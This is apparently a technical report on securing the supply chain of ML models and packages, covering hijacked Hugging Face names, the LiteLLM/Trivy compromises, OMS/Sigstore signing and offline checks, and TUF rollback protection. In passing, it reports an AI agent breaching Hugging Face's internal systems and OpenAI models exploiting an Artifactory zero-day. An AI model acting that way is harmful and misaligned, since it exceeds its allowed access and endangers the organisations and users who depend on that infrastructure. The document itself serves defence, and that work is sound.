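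Saraf and Balassiano tested this on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models from Hugging Face whose publishers had deleted their accounts. For each test, the researchers registered an abandoned name and uploaded a model containing code that opened a remote command line. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the machines running them, although on Google's service this was a container with limited permissions. They then removed the code. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models by names anyone could claim. Google has scanned for abandoned models daily since the researchers reported the problem in February 2025.

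These were demonstrations, and the researchers do not report that criminals had used the method. It is also easy to defend against. Hugging Face stores models in Git, a version control system that gives each saved state of the files, called a commit, its own identifier. If the fetcher requests a particular commit by its identifier, the download fails because an attacker's new repository will not contain that commit. Keeping an internal copy also works because the organisation no longer needs the outside address.

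Pinning a commit protects only the version already chosen. When staff select a new commit for an update, the publisher's account could have a new owner under the same name. They need evidence that the publisher hasn't changed, such as a signature that verifies with the key they used last time.

### A compromised hub

An intruder who controls the hub could replace files under a genuine publisher's name, without needing a look-alike account or a change of ownership. The agent that entered Hugging Face in July 2026 gained access to internal systems, but Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that the company had seen no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications.

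That is a weaker assurance than the digest check on the company's own container images and packages. To get the same assurance for a model that someone else uploaded, an investigator needs a digest recorded somewhere the intruder could not reach. An organisation would have one if it had downloaded the model earlier and kept its own record. A pinned commit helps only if the operator recomputes the digests, because a compromised hub could serve different files for the same request.

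Waiting a few days before using an update may not be enough. The agent's recorded actions ran from 9 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. A team that downloaded a model on 10 July and waited three days would have put it into service before the disclosure. Keeping the old version in service until the hub finished its investigation would have been safer, but only a team that already had an internal copy could have done so without inconvenience.

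### The compromised scanner and LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives programs a single interface to many language models, and a team might use it to connect its analysis scripts to a local model. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public registry for Python libraries. The malware searched for SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. Version 1.82.8 also included a ".pth" file, which Python reads at start-up, so the malware could run even in programs that did not use LiteLLM.

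The attack began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner that many projects run automatically whenever they build their software. Korolevski and Polkovnychenko (2026), in *Popular litellm Python package is the latest victim*, trace Trivy's compromise to an automated workflow on the code-hosting site GitHub, which the attackers abused through a feature called "pull_request_target". PyPI warns that this feature is difficult to use securely because outsiders can trigger it with input they control.

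Xygeni's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* describes how the compromise of the Trivy scanner spread to LiteLLM. LiteLLM's build process requested Trivy by a tag, a label that its owner can move to a different version, instead of by a fixed commit. After the attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March, the build process therefore ran the malicious version automatically. That version copied the token that LiteLLM used to publish on PyPI, and the attackers used it to upload their own packages directly, without altering the source code on GitHub.

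The LiteLLM attack was part of a longer campaign by a group known as TeamPCP. Akamai reports that the attackers pushed malicious updates to a second security scanner, Checkmarx KICS, on 23 March. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) also reports a worm on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and two malicious releases of the Python package telnyx on 27 March.

There is good evidence that the LiteLLM compromise began with Trivy. In March, LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) said only that the company believed this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 2 April after PyPI staff had worked with the maintainers, states it as fact. Akamai reports that the malicious LiteLLM versions carried the same credential stealer as the Trivy attack, which provides some technical support.

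Security scanners are useful targets because they run automatically, read nearly everything, and often have access to a project's secrets. In an isolated staging area, an incident team's compromised scanner would have few secrets to steal and no way to send them out, but it could mark a malicious package as safe. The scanner's updates therefore need the same pinning and checks as updates to any other software, and the key the organisation uses to sign approved packages should never be on the machine that runs the scanner.

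Accounts differ on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM gives about 40 minutes, Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* gives approximately three hours, and PyPI gives 2 hours 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is the most credible because PyPI runs the registry and the figure fits the number of downloads. PyPI counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. At that rate, there would have been only 68,000 downloads in 40 minutes, even if every installation had fetched a malicious version.

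From the same numbers, PyPI calculates that 40 to 50 per cent of all installations requested the latest version instead of a fixed one. Users who had pinned an earlier version were safe. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were also safe, because its build fixed the version of each dependency. LiteLLM could have prevented the theft of its token by pinning Trivy to a commit.

Another attack followed on 11 May, when researchers at the security company Aikido found malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and two PyPI packages. One was version 2.4.6 of mistralai, the model developer Mistral's official Python library. Its malware ran as soon as a program imported the library. LiteLLM's users were safe this time because LiteLLM does not use the library.

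LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March, adding isolated build environments and container image signing, and adopting PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which replaces stored tokens with short-lived credentials. Attackers still breached it on 21 October. LiteLLM (2026) says that its own pipeline "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, which stole credentials and loaded tools for remote control. This version went to the container registries as well as PyPI, so pulling the new official image would have installed the malware, although pulling the official image had been safe in March.

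Checking the publisher's identity would not have caught this release, because it came from the genuine publisher. A signature made by the release process would presumably have verified too, because the attackers interfered before the signing step. Pinning an earlier version would have kept the malicious release out, since LiteLLM says all previous versions were safe, and so would waiting a short time before adopting the new one. LiteLLM has since replaced its signing key and changed its signing method, but a new key won't help if the build process signs malicious code again.

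### Pinning, waiting and keeping an internal copy

Pinning a version number is weaker than pinning a file. One release on PyPI can include several files, such as one for each operating system, and an attacker with a stolen token could add a malicious file to a release that users had trusted for years. Willison (2026) notes that PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. A lock file that lists the digest of every permitted file protects newer releases too, because the installer refuses any other file. PyPI notes that the common command "pip freeze" does not produce such a lock file, since it records names and versions without digests.

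Waiting to adopt a new release gives other people time to find malware in it. PyPI calls this a dependency cooldown and gives three days as an example. The table compares how long several malicious releases went undetected or remained available.

| Malicious release | Published | Time until discovery or removal |
|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March 2026 | 2 hours 32 minutes until quarantine, according to PyPI |
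| telnyx 4.87.1 and 4.87.2 | 27 March 2026 | 3 hours 42 minutes until quarantine |
| Six repositories from anthfu | 24 April 2026 | HiddenLayer reported them 13 days later |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October 2026 | Contained the same day |
| The AI agent's 13 repositories | 24 November 2026 | Hugging Face disabled them the same day |

A three-day cooldown would have been enough in every case except the anthfu repositories, where two weeks would have been barely enough. An incident team can usually wait that long for new weights, but not for a security fix. PyPI recommends combining a cooldown with a tool that identifies security fixes, and notes that two popular update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, exempt these fixes from the cooldown by default.

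Willison, who considers cooldowns probably the best defence at present, describes them as relying on "the hope" that someone else will spot the attack. This depends partly on other users installing the update first. In the LiteLLM case, PyPI received 13 reports from concerned users, but if everyone waited three days, the first users would encounter the malware three days later. Security researchers also scan new packages regularly and do not need to wait for victims. A more serious limitation for models is that a backdoor in the weights may go unnoticed however long the organisation waits, whereas researchers know how to find the traces left by a program that steals passwords.

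These rules are easier to enforce with an internal mirror, which is a store inside the organisation that supplies machines with models and software in place of the public sites. Some mirrors are caches that fetch a package from outside the first time anyone requests it, and these would have delivered the malicious LiteLLM versions like any other update. To work as a control, the mirror has to contain only packages that staff have pinned, held for the required time and approved. The model store described earlier is a mirror of this kind. Saraf and Balassiano similarly recommend copying a model into trusted storage only after thorough scanning and verification.

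The mirror protects against later changes outside the organisation, including deleted accounts, reused names and tampering at the hub. It also preserves any malware that was in a package when staff approved it, so the organisation needs a record of which machines installed each version. Mirror software such as JFrog's Artifactory can also contain flaws. JFrog released fixes for those that OpenAI's models had exploited, according to The Hacker News' *JFrog Confirms OpenAI Models Exploited Artifactory Zero-Day Before Hugging Face Breach* (2026). An organisation that runs its own Artifactory server must install these fixes itself.

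## Signing a model package and checking the signature offline

When staff choose a new model version, they have no pinned digest for it, so they need a signature from a key the team already trusts. The main format for this is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. OpenSSF launched version 1.0 of the signing tool on 4 April 2025. Google, HiddenLayer and NVIDIA built the format, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues from those companies announced it that June in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

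### How OMS signs a package

The tool first computes a digest of every file, using SHA-256 unless the publisher selects another function. Sigstore's *model_signing.hashing*, the documentation for this step, adds that the tool can cut large files into one-gigabyte pieces and hash them in parallel, which makes the manifest longer. (Sigstore is an open-source project that provides tools and public services for signing software.)

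The tool then writes the manifest as an in-toto statement, a standard form for claims about software, and labels it as a model signature. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature into an envelope. In simplified form, the signature is s = Sign(private key, document type + statement). Including the document type prevents anyone from presenting a signature made for one kind of document as a signature on another.

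Finally, the tool stores the envelope in a Sigstore bundle, a small file that also contains what is needed to check the signature, such as a public key or certificate. The bundle is stored beside the model and leaves the model's files unchanged. A forger can put their own public key in a bundle, so the verifier has to compare that key with something it already trusts.

To verify a package, the tool checks the signature on the statement and then compares the manifest with fresh digests of the files on disk.

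One signature over the whole list of files is better than a signature on each file. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) points out that users can mix separately signed files from different versions. An attacker could do the same, for example by pairing new weights with an old chat template, and every signature would still verify.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a list of digests lets users check only the files they need, which helps when a hub offers the same weights as both safetensors and pickle files. The tool is stricter by default, and verification failed when Red Hat deleted one file from a signed model. A team that wants only the safetensors files can download the whole package, verify it, and then delete the rest.

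### Key pairs, certificates and Sigstore

The simplest way to sign is with a long-lived key pair, but a thief can use a stolen private key until every user has learned of the theft and stopped accepting the key. The tool can use a key stored in a hardware device, which is harder to copy, but an intruder on the connected machine may still be able to make the device sign.

With a certificate chain, the verifier trusts a root certificate instead of a particular signing key. The root's owner issues certificates for signing keys, so the publisher can replace a signing key without asking users to install anything. NVIDIA's instructions use this method. It suits companies that already run their own certificate authority. A self-signed certificate offers little advantage over a bare key.

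Sigstore removes the need to keep a signing key. The signer, which can be a person or a program, logs in through an identity provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, then issues a certificate that ties a temporary key to that identity. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the certificate as lasting just long enough to sign one model. A thief who finds the key later cannot use it to make new signatures that verify.

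The verifier specifies whose signature it expects and which provider must have confirmed the signer's identity. For an automated build on GitHub, that identity includes the repository, the workflow file and the branch, as Red Hat's *Model Transparency* shows. A team can therefore reject a package signed from the wrong workflow, even if the right company's account signed it.

Sigstore also records each signature in Rekor, its public transparency log, which arranges its entries in a Merkle tree. The log hashes each entry, hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single digest, the root, depends on every entry. To prove that an entry is in the log, it supplies the neighbouring digest at each level of the tree. The verifier combines these with the entry's digest and checks that the result matches the root, which the log has signed. A tree with n entries has about log₂ n levels,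 so a proof for a log of a billion entries contains about 30 digests, or 960 bytes.

An insider who can log in with the company's identity can still produce a valid signature, but the signature will appear in the public log, where the company can find it. Sigstore's claim that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them is therefore too strong. Someone has to check the log for such signatures, and Red Hat tells publishers to monitor it for their own identities.

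The log is particularly useful against an attack on one organisation. An intruder could steal a publisher's key and send a malicious model only to the incident team investigating that intruder. Without a log, nobody outside the team would see the signature. Google (2025) similarly argues that public logs make it difficult to give different users different models unnoticed.

A dishonest log operator could still show the victim one set of entries and everyone else another. In *Best practices for signature verifcation*, a message to a security mailing list, Josefsson (2026) does not consider Sigstore's dependence on a central log a major problem, because monitors and witnesses check the log. A witness is an independent party that countersigns the log's root after confirming that no earlier entries were changed or removed.

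| Method | What the verifier must already have | What an attacker needs | Where misuse would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key pair | The publisher's public key | The private key | Only in the packages that users receive |
| Certificate chain | The root certificate | A signing key and its certificate, or control of the authority | In the authority's records, if it issued a new certificate |
| Sigstore | The expected identity and provider, and Sigstore's root keys | Control of the publisher's login or build process | In the public log |

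### A worked example

Suppose a publisher signs a package that contains three weight files, config.json and chat_template.jinja. The manifest has five entries, and the untouched package passes.

If someone changes one byte of the second weight file, the signature on the manifest remains valid because the manifest has not changed. Verification fails because the file's new digest does not match its entry in the manifest. If the attacker also edits the manifest to match the altered file, the signature check fails instead. The error message can be misleading. Red Hat got "Signature mismatch" after deleting config.json from an IBM model, although the signature was valid and the fault was in the files. A damaged download also causes a digest mismatch, so the team should fetch the package again before concluding that someone tampered with it.

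If someone adds a sixth file, such as a Python program, the five original files still match, but the manifest does not list the new one. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, which applies OMS to instructions and scripts for AI agents, says that strict verification should fail here, and that users can permit such files with the option "--ignore-unsigned-files". An incident team should not use that option on a model. Some runtimes load a chat template if a file with the expected name is present, so an added file can take effect even if no signed file refers to it.

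Even during strict verification, the tool ignores Git's own files and folders by default, including ".git", where Git looks for scripts to run during certain operations. Staff should delete these folders before they promote the package. By default, the tool stops with an error if it finds a symbolic link, which is a pointer to a file stored elsewhere, but NVIDIA's command for its own models turns this protection off. A link could point outside the package to a file that later changes, so the promoted copy should contain only real files.

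The missing template is the most dangerous of the three faults because verification can succeed. Suppose the publisher tells the tool to ignore chat_template.jinja when signing, which leaves four entries in the manifest. If the verifier ignores the same file, an attacker can replace the template and verification will still succeed. If the verifier hashes every file, verification fails because the template isn't listed in the manifest.

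Users may not notice which of these settings applies. According to Sigstore's *model_signing*, the tool can detect the hashing settings automatically during verification, so a publisher's exclusion may well carry over to the user's check. Users can catch this by reading the manifest, which is ordinary text in a simple encoding inside the bundle. Red Hat prints it with a single command. A script on the fetcher can compare the manifest with the directory and reject the package if the manifest omits any file that the runtime will read.

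### What a valid signature leaves open

A publisher can sign a model that contains a backdoor, knowingly or not, and the signature will verify. NVIDIA writes of agent skills, "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." CoSAI also says that signing does not guarantee a model's performance or robustness.

An intruder may also have compromised the signer, for example by altering a model's weights after training so that the publisher signs the altered version. CoSAI recommends signing at the end of training and again at publication, so that comparing the two would reveal changes made in between. NVIDIA signs just before it publishes, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. That protects a model from then on, but a user who checks only this signature cannot tell whether the model was changed between training and signing.

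Signatures are most effective against a compromised hub. CoSAI says signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a distributor altering a model, which is true only if users verify every package and obtain the publisher's key or identity from a source other than the hub. An attacker who controls the hub could remove the signature and hope that users accept the package anyway, or supply an older version with a genuine signature. Once a publisher has begun signing, the fetcher should refuse unsigned packages from that publisher.

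The verifier must also check that the signature comes from the expected signer. The account that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed its package under its own identity, and the signature would have been valid. In docs.rs' *sigstore_verify/verify.rs*, the source code of a library that checks Sigstore signatures, the expected identity is an optional setting. A script that leaves it out would presumably accept a valid signature from anyone.

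### Checking a signature without internet access

The fetcher is online and can check a publisher's signature in the usual way. The staging area should check it again, because an intruder who controls the fetcher could make it report success for any package. The staging area has no internet connection, so staff have to bring in everything the check requires.

docs.rs' *Crate sigstore_verify* shows the four inputs: the files, the bundle, the expected identity and provider, and the trusted root. The trusted root is a file that contains the public keys of Sigstore's certificate authority and log. With these inputs, a disconnected machine can do the following:

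1. Check that Sigstore's authority issued the signer's certificate, and that it names the expected identity and provider.
2. Recompute the log's root from the proof in the bundle, and check the log's signature on it.
3. Check that the recorded signing time falls within the certificate's short life. The library allows 60 seconds for clocks that disagree.
4. Check the signature on the manifest with the key in the certificate, then hash the files and compare them.

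With a key pair, the machine needs only the public key and can go straight to the fourth step. If the package was signed using a certificate chain, the machine first checks the chain against the root certificate. The signing certificate will have expired long before most users check it, but this doesn't matter if the package was signed while the certificate was valid.

The trusted root is the hardest part to deliver safely. Sigstore distributes its keys through The Update Framework (TUF), which starts from an initial root file and uses it to authenticate later changes, including replacement keys. This normally happens over the internet. Red Hat's version of the tool also accepts a trust configuration file directly through the "--trust-config" option, and a team can carry that file on removable media. Red Hat's instructions do not specifically cover disconnected machines, so a team should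 rehearse the procedure with the network disconnected before relying on it.

Users still need a trustworthy way to get the initial root. Josefsson complains that newer signing systems have given up on the problem of distributing public keys, which the older PGP system at least tries to solve. Some official instructions support his complaint. Red Hat's example downloads Sigstore's initial root from a web address and registers it without a second check. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* tells users to download the model, the signature and the certificate separately, but all three come from NVIDIA's services. An intruder who controlled those services could supply a malicious model with a matching signature and certificate.

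A team can reduce this risk by obtaining the certificate or root once, well before it needs an update. Two staff members download it over different networks, compare digests and, where possible, confirm the digest with a contact at the publisher. They install it when they build the staging machine and use the same copy to check every later package. An intruder who later compromises the publisher's download service can't replace that copy. But if the first copy was false, every later check is unreliable.

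The verification program needs the same care, since a malicious one could approve everything. NVIDIA recommends checking the digest of the tool's installation package against a known value. The software is also fairly young. The page for *model-signing 1.1.1*, released in October 2025, classes it as alpha, and PyPI (2026) describes Red Hat's April 2026 build as a technology preview. After each update, it is sensible to test the tool on a small signed package with a changed byte, an added file and an unlisted template.

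A machine without access to the live log cannot search for other signatures under the publisher's identity or compare its copy of the log's root with the one others see. It also cannot detect that the publisher has disowned a signature or that Sigstore has replaced a key. If its keys are outdated, it may reject a genuine new package or continue to trust a key that Sigstore has withdrawn.

Being offline makes less difference to the signature check itself, because an online verifier normally relies on the same proof in the bundle and does not check whether the publisher has objected since. Staff can make up for part of the difference before the fetcher passes on a package, by searching the log for unexpected signatures and reading the publisher's security notices. They can also bring in new trusted roots through the update path, as a separate item that someone has to approve, because a root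 that arrives with a model and is installed automatically can't be relied on to authenticate that model.

### Which publishers sign their models

NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC Catalog since March 2025, and calls NGC the first major model hub to offer this. IBM signs its Granite models through Sigstore, but IBM's *Signature verification* describes the feature as experimental and warns of breaking changes. In its instructions, the signing address is "granite.preview@ibm.com" in the text but has capital letters in the command. A verifier may treat the two spellings as different, so a team should copy the exact identity from a certificate it has checked.

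In 2025, HiddenLayer described Google as being at the prototype stage. Google owns Kaggle, another site for sharing models, and Sigstore designed its library so that Kaggle and Hugging Face could integrate it. A hub could then verify a signature when a publisher uploads a model, or sign the model itself if the publisher has not. In April 2025, Red Hat listed integration with Hugging Face as a future possibility. Whether either hub has adopted OMS since is unclear. If a hub signed an unsigned upload, the signature would protect against later changes to the files but would not show that the uploader was the genuine publisher.

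NVIDIA's commitment covers NGC but does not mention the packages it publishes on Hugging Face, such as its quantized copy of GLM-5.2. A detached signature works regardless of where the files came from. If a publisher offers identical packages on both sites, a team can download the model from Hugging Face and check it with the signature from NGC. The check fails if the packages differ in any file that the manifest covers.

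For other publishers, staff have to look in the repository for a signature file. Its name varies: NVIDIA's tool saves it as "result.sigstore", while Red Hat's example produces "model.sig". If there is no signature, staff can record digests when they first download the package and compare them with digests that other organisations obtained independently. This would reveal a package altered for one victim, but not one altered for everybody.

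### The organisation's own signature

An approver adds an internal signature to each package to show that staff accepted exactly these files, whether or not the publisher signed them. The signature also covers any changes the team has made, such as a replaced chat template. CoSAI's scheme supports this because it lets parties other than the publisher make separate signed claims about a model.

The approver works from the untouched copy in the staging area, removes files the team will not use and makes any approved changes. If any change affects how the model runs, staff test the finished package again before signing. The approver then adds a short text file that records the publisher, the original commit, the test results, the names of those who approved the package and an internal version number. OMS reserves a section for such notes, but Maruseac and colleagues describe support for it as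 a future addition. Putting the record inside the package lets the manifest cover it now. The version number will also help the receiving machine refuse an old package with a valid signature.

A key pair in a hardware device is enough to sign a model package. Sigstore's *model_signing.signing* documents support for such devices. The device should be attached to a separate machine that never loads a model and computes the digests itself. If that machine signed a manifest prepared on the test machine, malicious code on the test machine could substitute the digests of altered files.

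Sigstore's public service is a poor choice for internal approvals. It needs an internet connection, and outsiders could see in its log who signed packages for the team and when. Red Hat's tool also supports private Sigstore systems, but few teams approve enough packages to justify running one. A simpler substitute is a ledger of approvals kept by someone without access to the signing key. The receiving machine records every signature it accepts, and the ledger keeper regularly compares that record with the ledger. An unexplained signature in the machine's record would show that someone had used the key without approval.

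Staff install the public key on the receiving machine when they build it, so it can strictly verify each package without a connection to Sigstore or the publisher. An organisation worried about a dishonest or careless approver can require signatures from two people with different keys.

The same procedure can cover the runtime. Red Hat's tool signs container images and can compare local model files with a signed image. Some software publishers also sign their releases, such as ONNX, which maintains a common format for models and publishes Sigstore attestations that show which automated build produced each Python package. The fetcher can check these attestations before the team adds its own signature. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* introduces a component that validates models on systems that use Kubernetes, a program for managing containers.

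### Provenance records

An OMS signature identifies the files but gives little information about how the publisher made them. Provenance formats record that information. SLSA's *Software attestations*, from a project that sets levels of supply-chain security, distinguishes a signature on a file from an attestation, which is a signed statement about the file. A program can read attestations and apply a rule, such as accepting only models that a particular build system produced.

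CoSAI divides these statements into claims about integrity, about the process and inputs that produced a model, and about other properties such as a benchmark score. It also describes three stages of adoption, in which publishers first sign packages, then link each model to the models and data it came from, and finally publish detailed records that software can check against an organisation's policy. The OMS signatures that NVIDIA describes belong mainly to the first stage. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) explore in *Position* how Sigstore could also let publishers prove properties of their training datasets.

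A signed claim can still be false. CoSAI's approach lets each organisation decide whose claims to trust and withdraw that trust if a claim turns out to be false. This helps with accountability afterwards, but an incident team has to decide whether to use a model before it knows whether the claims about it are true.

Machine-learning bills of materials list a model's components and origins, usually in CycloneDX or SPDX format. *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) objects that they record this history without cryptographic verification. A publisher can partly fix this by including the bill of materials in the signed package.

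Sharif proposes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights and any quantized copy to each answer the model produces. The proposal is an individual draft, which anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that develops internet standards. It was due to expire on 2 October 2026 unless renewed, so teams can learn from its design but should not treat it as an established standard when buying products.

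Signing each answer would let investigators show later which model produced a finding. A team can get much of that benefit without waiting for a standard by recording a digest of the model in the case file beside every finding, along with the runtime version. Red Hat's tool can compute a single digest for an entire model.

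## Stopping old, withheld or revoked updates

Suppose version 7 of a model package has a flaw in its chat template and version 8 fixes it. The signature on version 7 still verifies, and the offline check in the previous section doesn't test whether a newer version exists. An attacker who knows how to exploit the flaw can therefore offer the old package without needing a stolen key.

Model signing does not yet fill this gap. A signature in CoSAI's scheme carries no version counter or expiry date. OpenSSF still plans to add the model's version, among other details, to the OMS format. Hubs show version numbers, but *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem* (2025) points out that users have to trust them, since nothing prevents a publisher from lying.

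### Attacks that use genuine files

In a rollback attack, the attacker delivers an old, correctly signed version with a known flaw in place of the current one. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending old information so that the machine does not detect the new version. A freeze is harder to notice because nothing on the machine changes, just as when no update has been released.

A mix-and-match attack combines files from different releases that the publisher never offered together. An OMS signature's manifest prevents this within one package, but an update may include several packages. If version 8 needs a newer runtime, an attacker could deliver the new weights with an older runtime whose file parser has a known flaw, and both signatures would verify.

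The receiving machine can stop some rollbacks by recording the highest internal version number it has accepted and rejecting anything lower. This doesn't help against a freeze, or with a model the team is installing for the first time, since the machine has no earlier number to compare against.

### The four roles in TUF

The Update Framework (TUF), which Sigstore uses to distribute its keys, covers all three attacks. Work on it began in 2009, after two researchers found security flaws in all the popular Linux package managers. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) explains the reasoning behind TUF. It counts an attack as successful even if it only leaves old software installed, as long as the updater does not detect a problem.

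TUF adds small signed files, called metadata, that describe the packages. Each metadata file has a version number and an expiry date. The client, the program that checks updates on the receiving machine, rejects a file that has expired or has a lower version number than one it has already accepted. Four roles sign the metadata, and each has one or more keys and a threshold, the number of different keys that must sign a file before the client accepts it.

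| Role | What it signs | What this stops |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The keys and thresholds of all four roles | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The name, size and digest of each package on offer | Packages that nobody approved |
| Snapshot | The current version number of every targets file | Mix-and-match attacks, and rollback of a single targets file |
| Timestamp | The version number and digest of the current snapshot file, signed again at short intervals | Freeze attacks, and rollback of the whole set |

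The client updates its root file, then reads the timestamp, snapshot and targets files in that order before fetching a package. It stops downloading when it reaches the size listed in the targets file, so an attacker can't fill the disk by sending endless data.

The roles are separate because their keys face different risks. The timestamp role has to sign often, so its key is usually kept on a connected machine where an intruder might reach it. The TUF specification recommends keeping the root, targets and snapshot keys offline. Samuel and colleagues accept that some projects will automate the snapshot role too.

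### An attacker offers version 7

Suppose the receiving machine last accepted timestamp file 41, snapshot file 20 and targets file 12, and targets file 12 lists only version 8 of the model. The attacker controls the server or disc that brings updates but has no keys. The attacker could try the following, in order:

1. Send version 7 alone. Its digest does not match the entry in targets file 12, so the client rejects it.
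2. Add targets file 11, which lists version 7 and carries a genuine signature. The client rejects it because snapshot file 20 names targets file 12.
3. Add snapshot file 19, which names targets file 11. Its digest does not match the one in timestamp file 41.
4. Add timestamp file 40, which matches snapshot file 19. The client has already accepted number 41, so it stops and reports a possible rollback.

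A machine that has not yet received timestamp file 41 will accept file 40, so the attacker can keep it on version 7, but only until file 40 expires.

This protection depends on what the targets file lists. TUF's counters apply to the metadata, not the models, so if targets file 12 listed both versions, a client that asked for version 7 by name would receive it as a trusted file. An organisation that runs TUF for its own approved packages should therefore list only the versions it wants in use. To return to version 7 later, it can publish targets file 13 with version 7 listed, without anyone having to switch off the rollback check.

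Programmers can also get the check wrong. Cybersecurity Help reports that the Go implementation of TUF did not correctly check for rollback in roles other than root, so a remote attacker could force clients to install older versions. A team can test for this by keeping outdated metadata and offering it to the receiving machine whenever the checking software changes.

### One stolen key, then two

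Suppose the targets role has three keys and a threshold of two. An attacker steals one key and signs a targets file that lists a malicious version 9. The client needs two valid signatures but finds only one, so it rejects the file. Signing twice with the same key does not help, because the client counts each key once. When the organisation discovers the theft, it uses its root keys to sign a new root file that replaces the stolen key.

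If the attacker steals a second key, the false targets file meets the threshold. According to Samuel and colleagues, this is still not enough to install malicious software. The client accepts a targets file only if the snapshot file refers to it, and a snapshot file only if the timestamp file refers to it, so the attacker also needs the snapshot and timestamp keys.

That conclusion holds for the 2010 design, in which the snapshot file contains a digest of the targets file. The current specification makes this digest optional and requires only the version number. Without the digest, an attacker with two targets keys could wait for a genuine targets file 13, sign a false file with the same number, and deliver it with the genuine snapshot and timestamp files, and it would pass every check. An incident team has few packages and gains nothing by leaving the digests out, so it should include them.

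Even with digests, the extra protection is modest if the snapshot and timestamp keys are both stored on an online server. An intruder who breaks into that server then needs only the two targets keys to install anything.

The benefit of a threshold is easy to estimate if thefts are independent. If an attacker has probability p of stealing any particular key in a year, the probability of stealing at least two out of three is 3p² − 2p³. If p is 5 per cent, requiring two keys reduces the risk from 5 per cent to about 0.7 per cent. The 5 per cent is only an illustration, since Samuel and colleagues say that nobody can easily determine the real figure. Independence matters more than the exact number. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together have the security of a single key, so keeping three hardware devices in the same drawer protects against a device breaking but not against theft.

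Samuel and colleagues recommend requiring signatures from more than one key for the root and targets roles, and consider a single key enough for each of the other two roles. They argue that even a small project can manage two keys and require both signatures. Requiring any two of three keys is more practical for an incident team, because the team can still approve an urgent fix when one key holder is away.

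Stealing enough root keys to meet the threshold is much worse, because the attacker can then name new keys for every role. The organisation has to deliver a new root file by some other trusted route. The TUF specification says it is safest to assume that attackers have already taken over the affected machines by that point.

### Expiry dates at an isolated site

TUF's designers chose short expiry dates with connected machines in mind. Samuel and colleagues suggest that the timestamp file should last at least one or two days if mirrors synchronise daily. An evidence side that receives a disc once a month can't work to that schedule.

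Suppose the timestamp file expires after 7 days, discs arrive every 30 days, and each disc takes 3 days to get from signing to the receiving machine. The file is valid for 4 days after arrival and expired for the next 26. An update installed on the day the disc arrives passes the check. If an incident begins two weeks later and the team tries to install a package it left on the disc, the client rejects it. Even the first installation fails if tests in the staging area finish more than a week after signing.

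A longer expiry solves this but gives an attacker more time to hide a new version. Let T be the interval between deliveries, d the delay between signing and arrival, and L the lifetime of the timestamp file. The site always has valid metadata if L is at least T + d, which is 33 days here. An attacker who replaces later discs with copies of the last genuine one can hide a new version for up to L days after the last genuine signing.

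If the metadata has a lifetime of 33 days, the attacker gains very little. A version released just after one disc was signed would take up to 33 days to arrive anyway, so the metadata expires at about the time the next genuine disc is due. Each extra day of lifetime leaves more room for a late delivery but also lets the attacker conceal an update for another day.

| Timestamp lifetime and delivery | Longest concealment | Cost |
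|---|---|---|
| 7 days, monthly discs | 7 days | No installation on 26 days out of 30 |
| 33 days, monthly discs | 33 days | A late disc blocks installation |
| 90 days, monthly discs | 90 days | An attacker can suppress two deliveries in a row before the metadata expires |
| 10 days, monthly packages and weekly metadata | 10 days | Somebody signs and carries a disc every week |

The last option works because the metadata is tiny compared with the weights. A timestamp file holds little more than a version number and a digest, so a team can deliver fresh metadata far more often than new packages. For any site with a one-way link, the best arrangement is probably to send a new timestamp file every day and keep the 7-day expiry.

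Frequent signing takes work, however, and people disagree about whether it is worthwhile. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls the regular re-signing "by far the most controversial part of TUF" and says that it addresses a fairly narrow threat. The threat is broader for an incident team, because an intruder whose exploit depends on an old log parser has a strong reason to delay the repair. Operators also have to sign on time. HERE's *Manage metadata expiry dates*, documentation for a vehicle update service, gives targets files 31 days by default and root files 365, and warns that operators who do not refresh the dates can't push updates.

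A site with a fixed delivery schedule can also detect a freeze without waiting for the expiry date. TUF clients treat a repeated version number in the timestamp file as normal, because a connected machine often checks when there is nothing new. If the team signs a new timestamp file for every disc, a repeated number means something has gone wrong, and the receiving machine can raise an alarm immediately. Staff can also raise an alarm when a disc fails to arrive.

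The team also has to decide what happens when metadata expires, because the specification leaves this to the software that uses TUF. Blocking new installations and alerting staff is sensible, but shutting down the model already in service would be a mistake, since an attacker could then stop an investigation by intercepting a disc.

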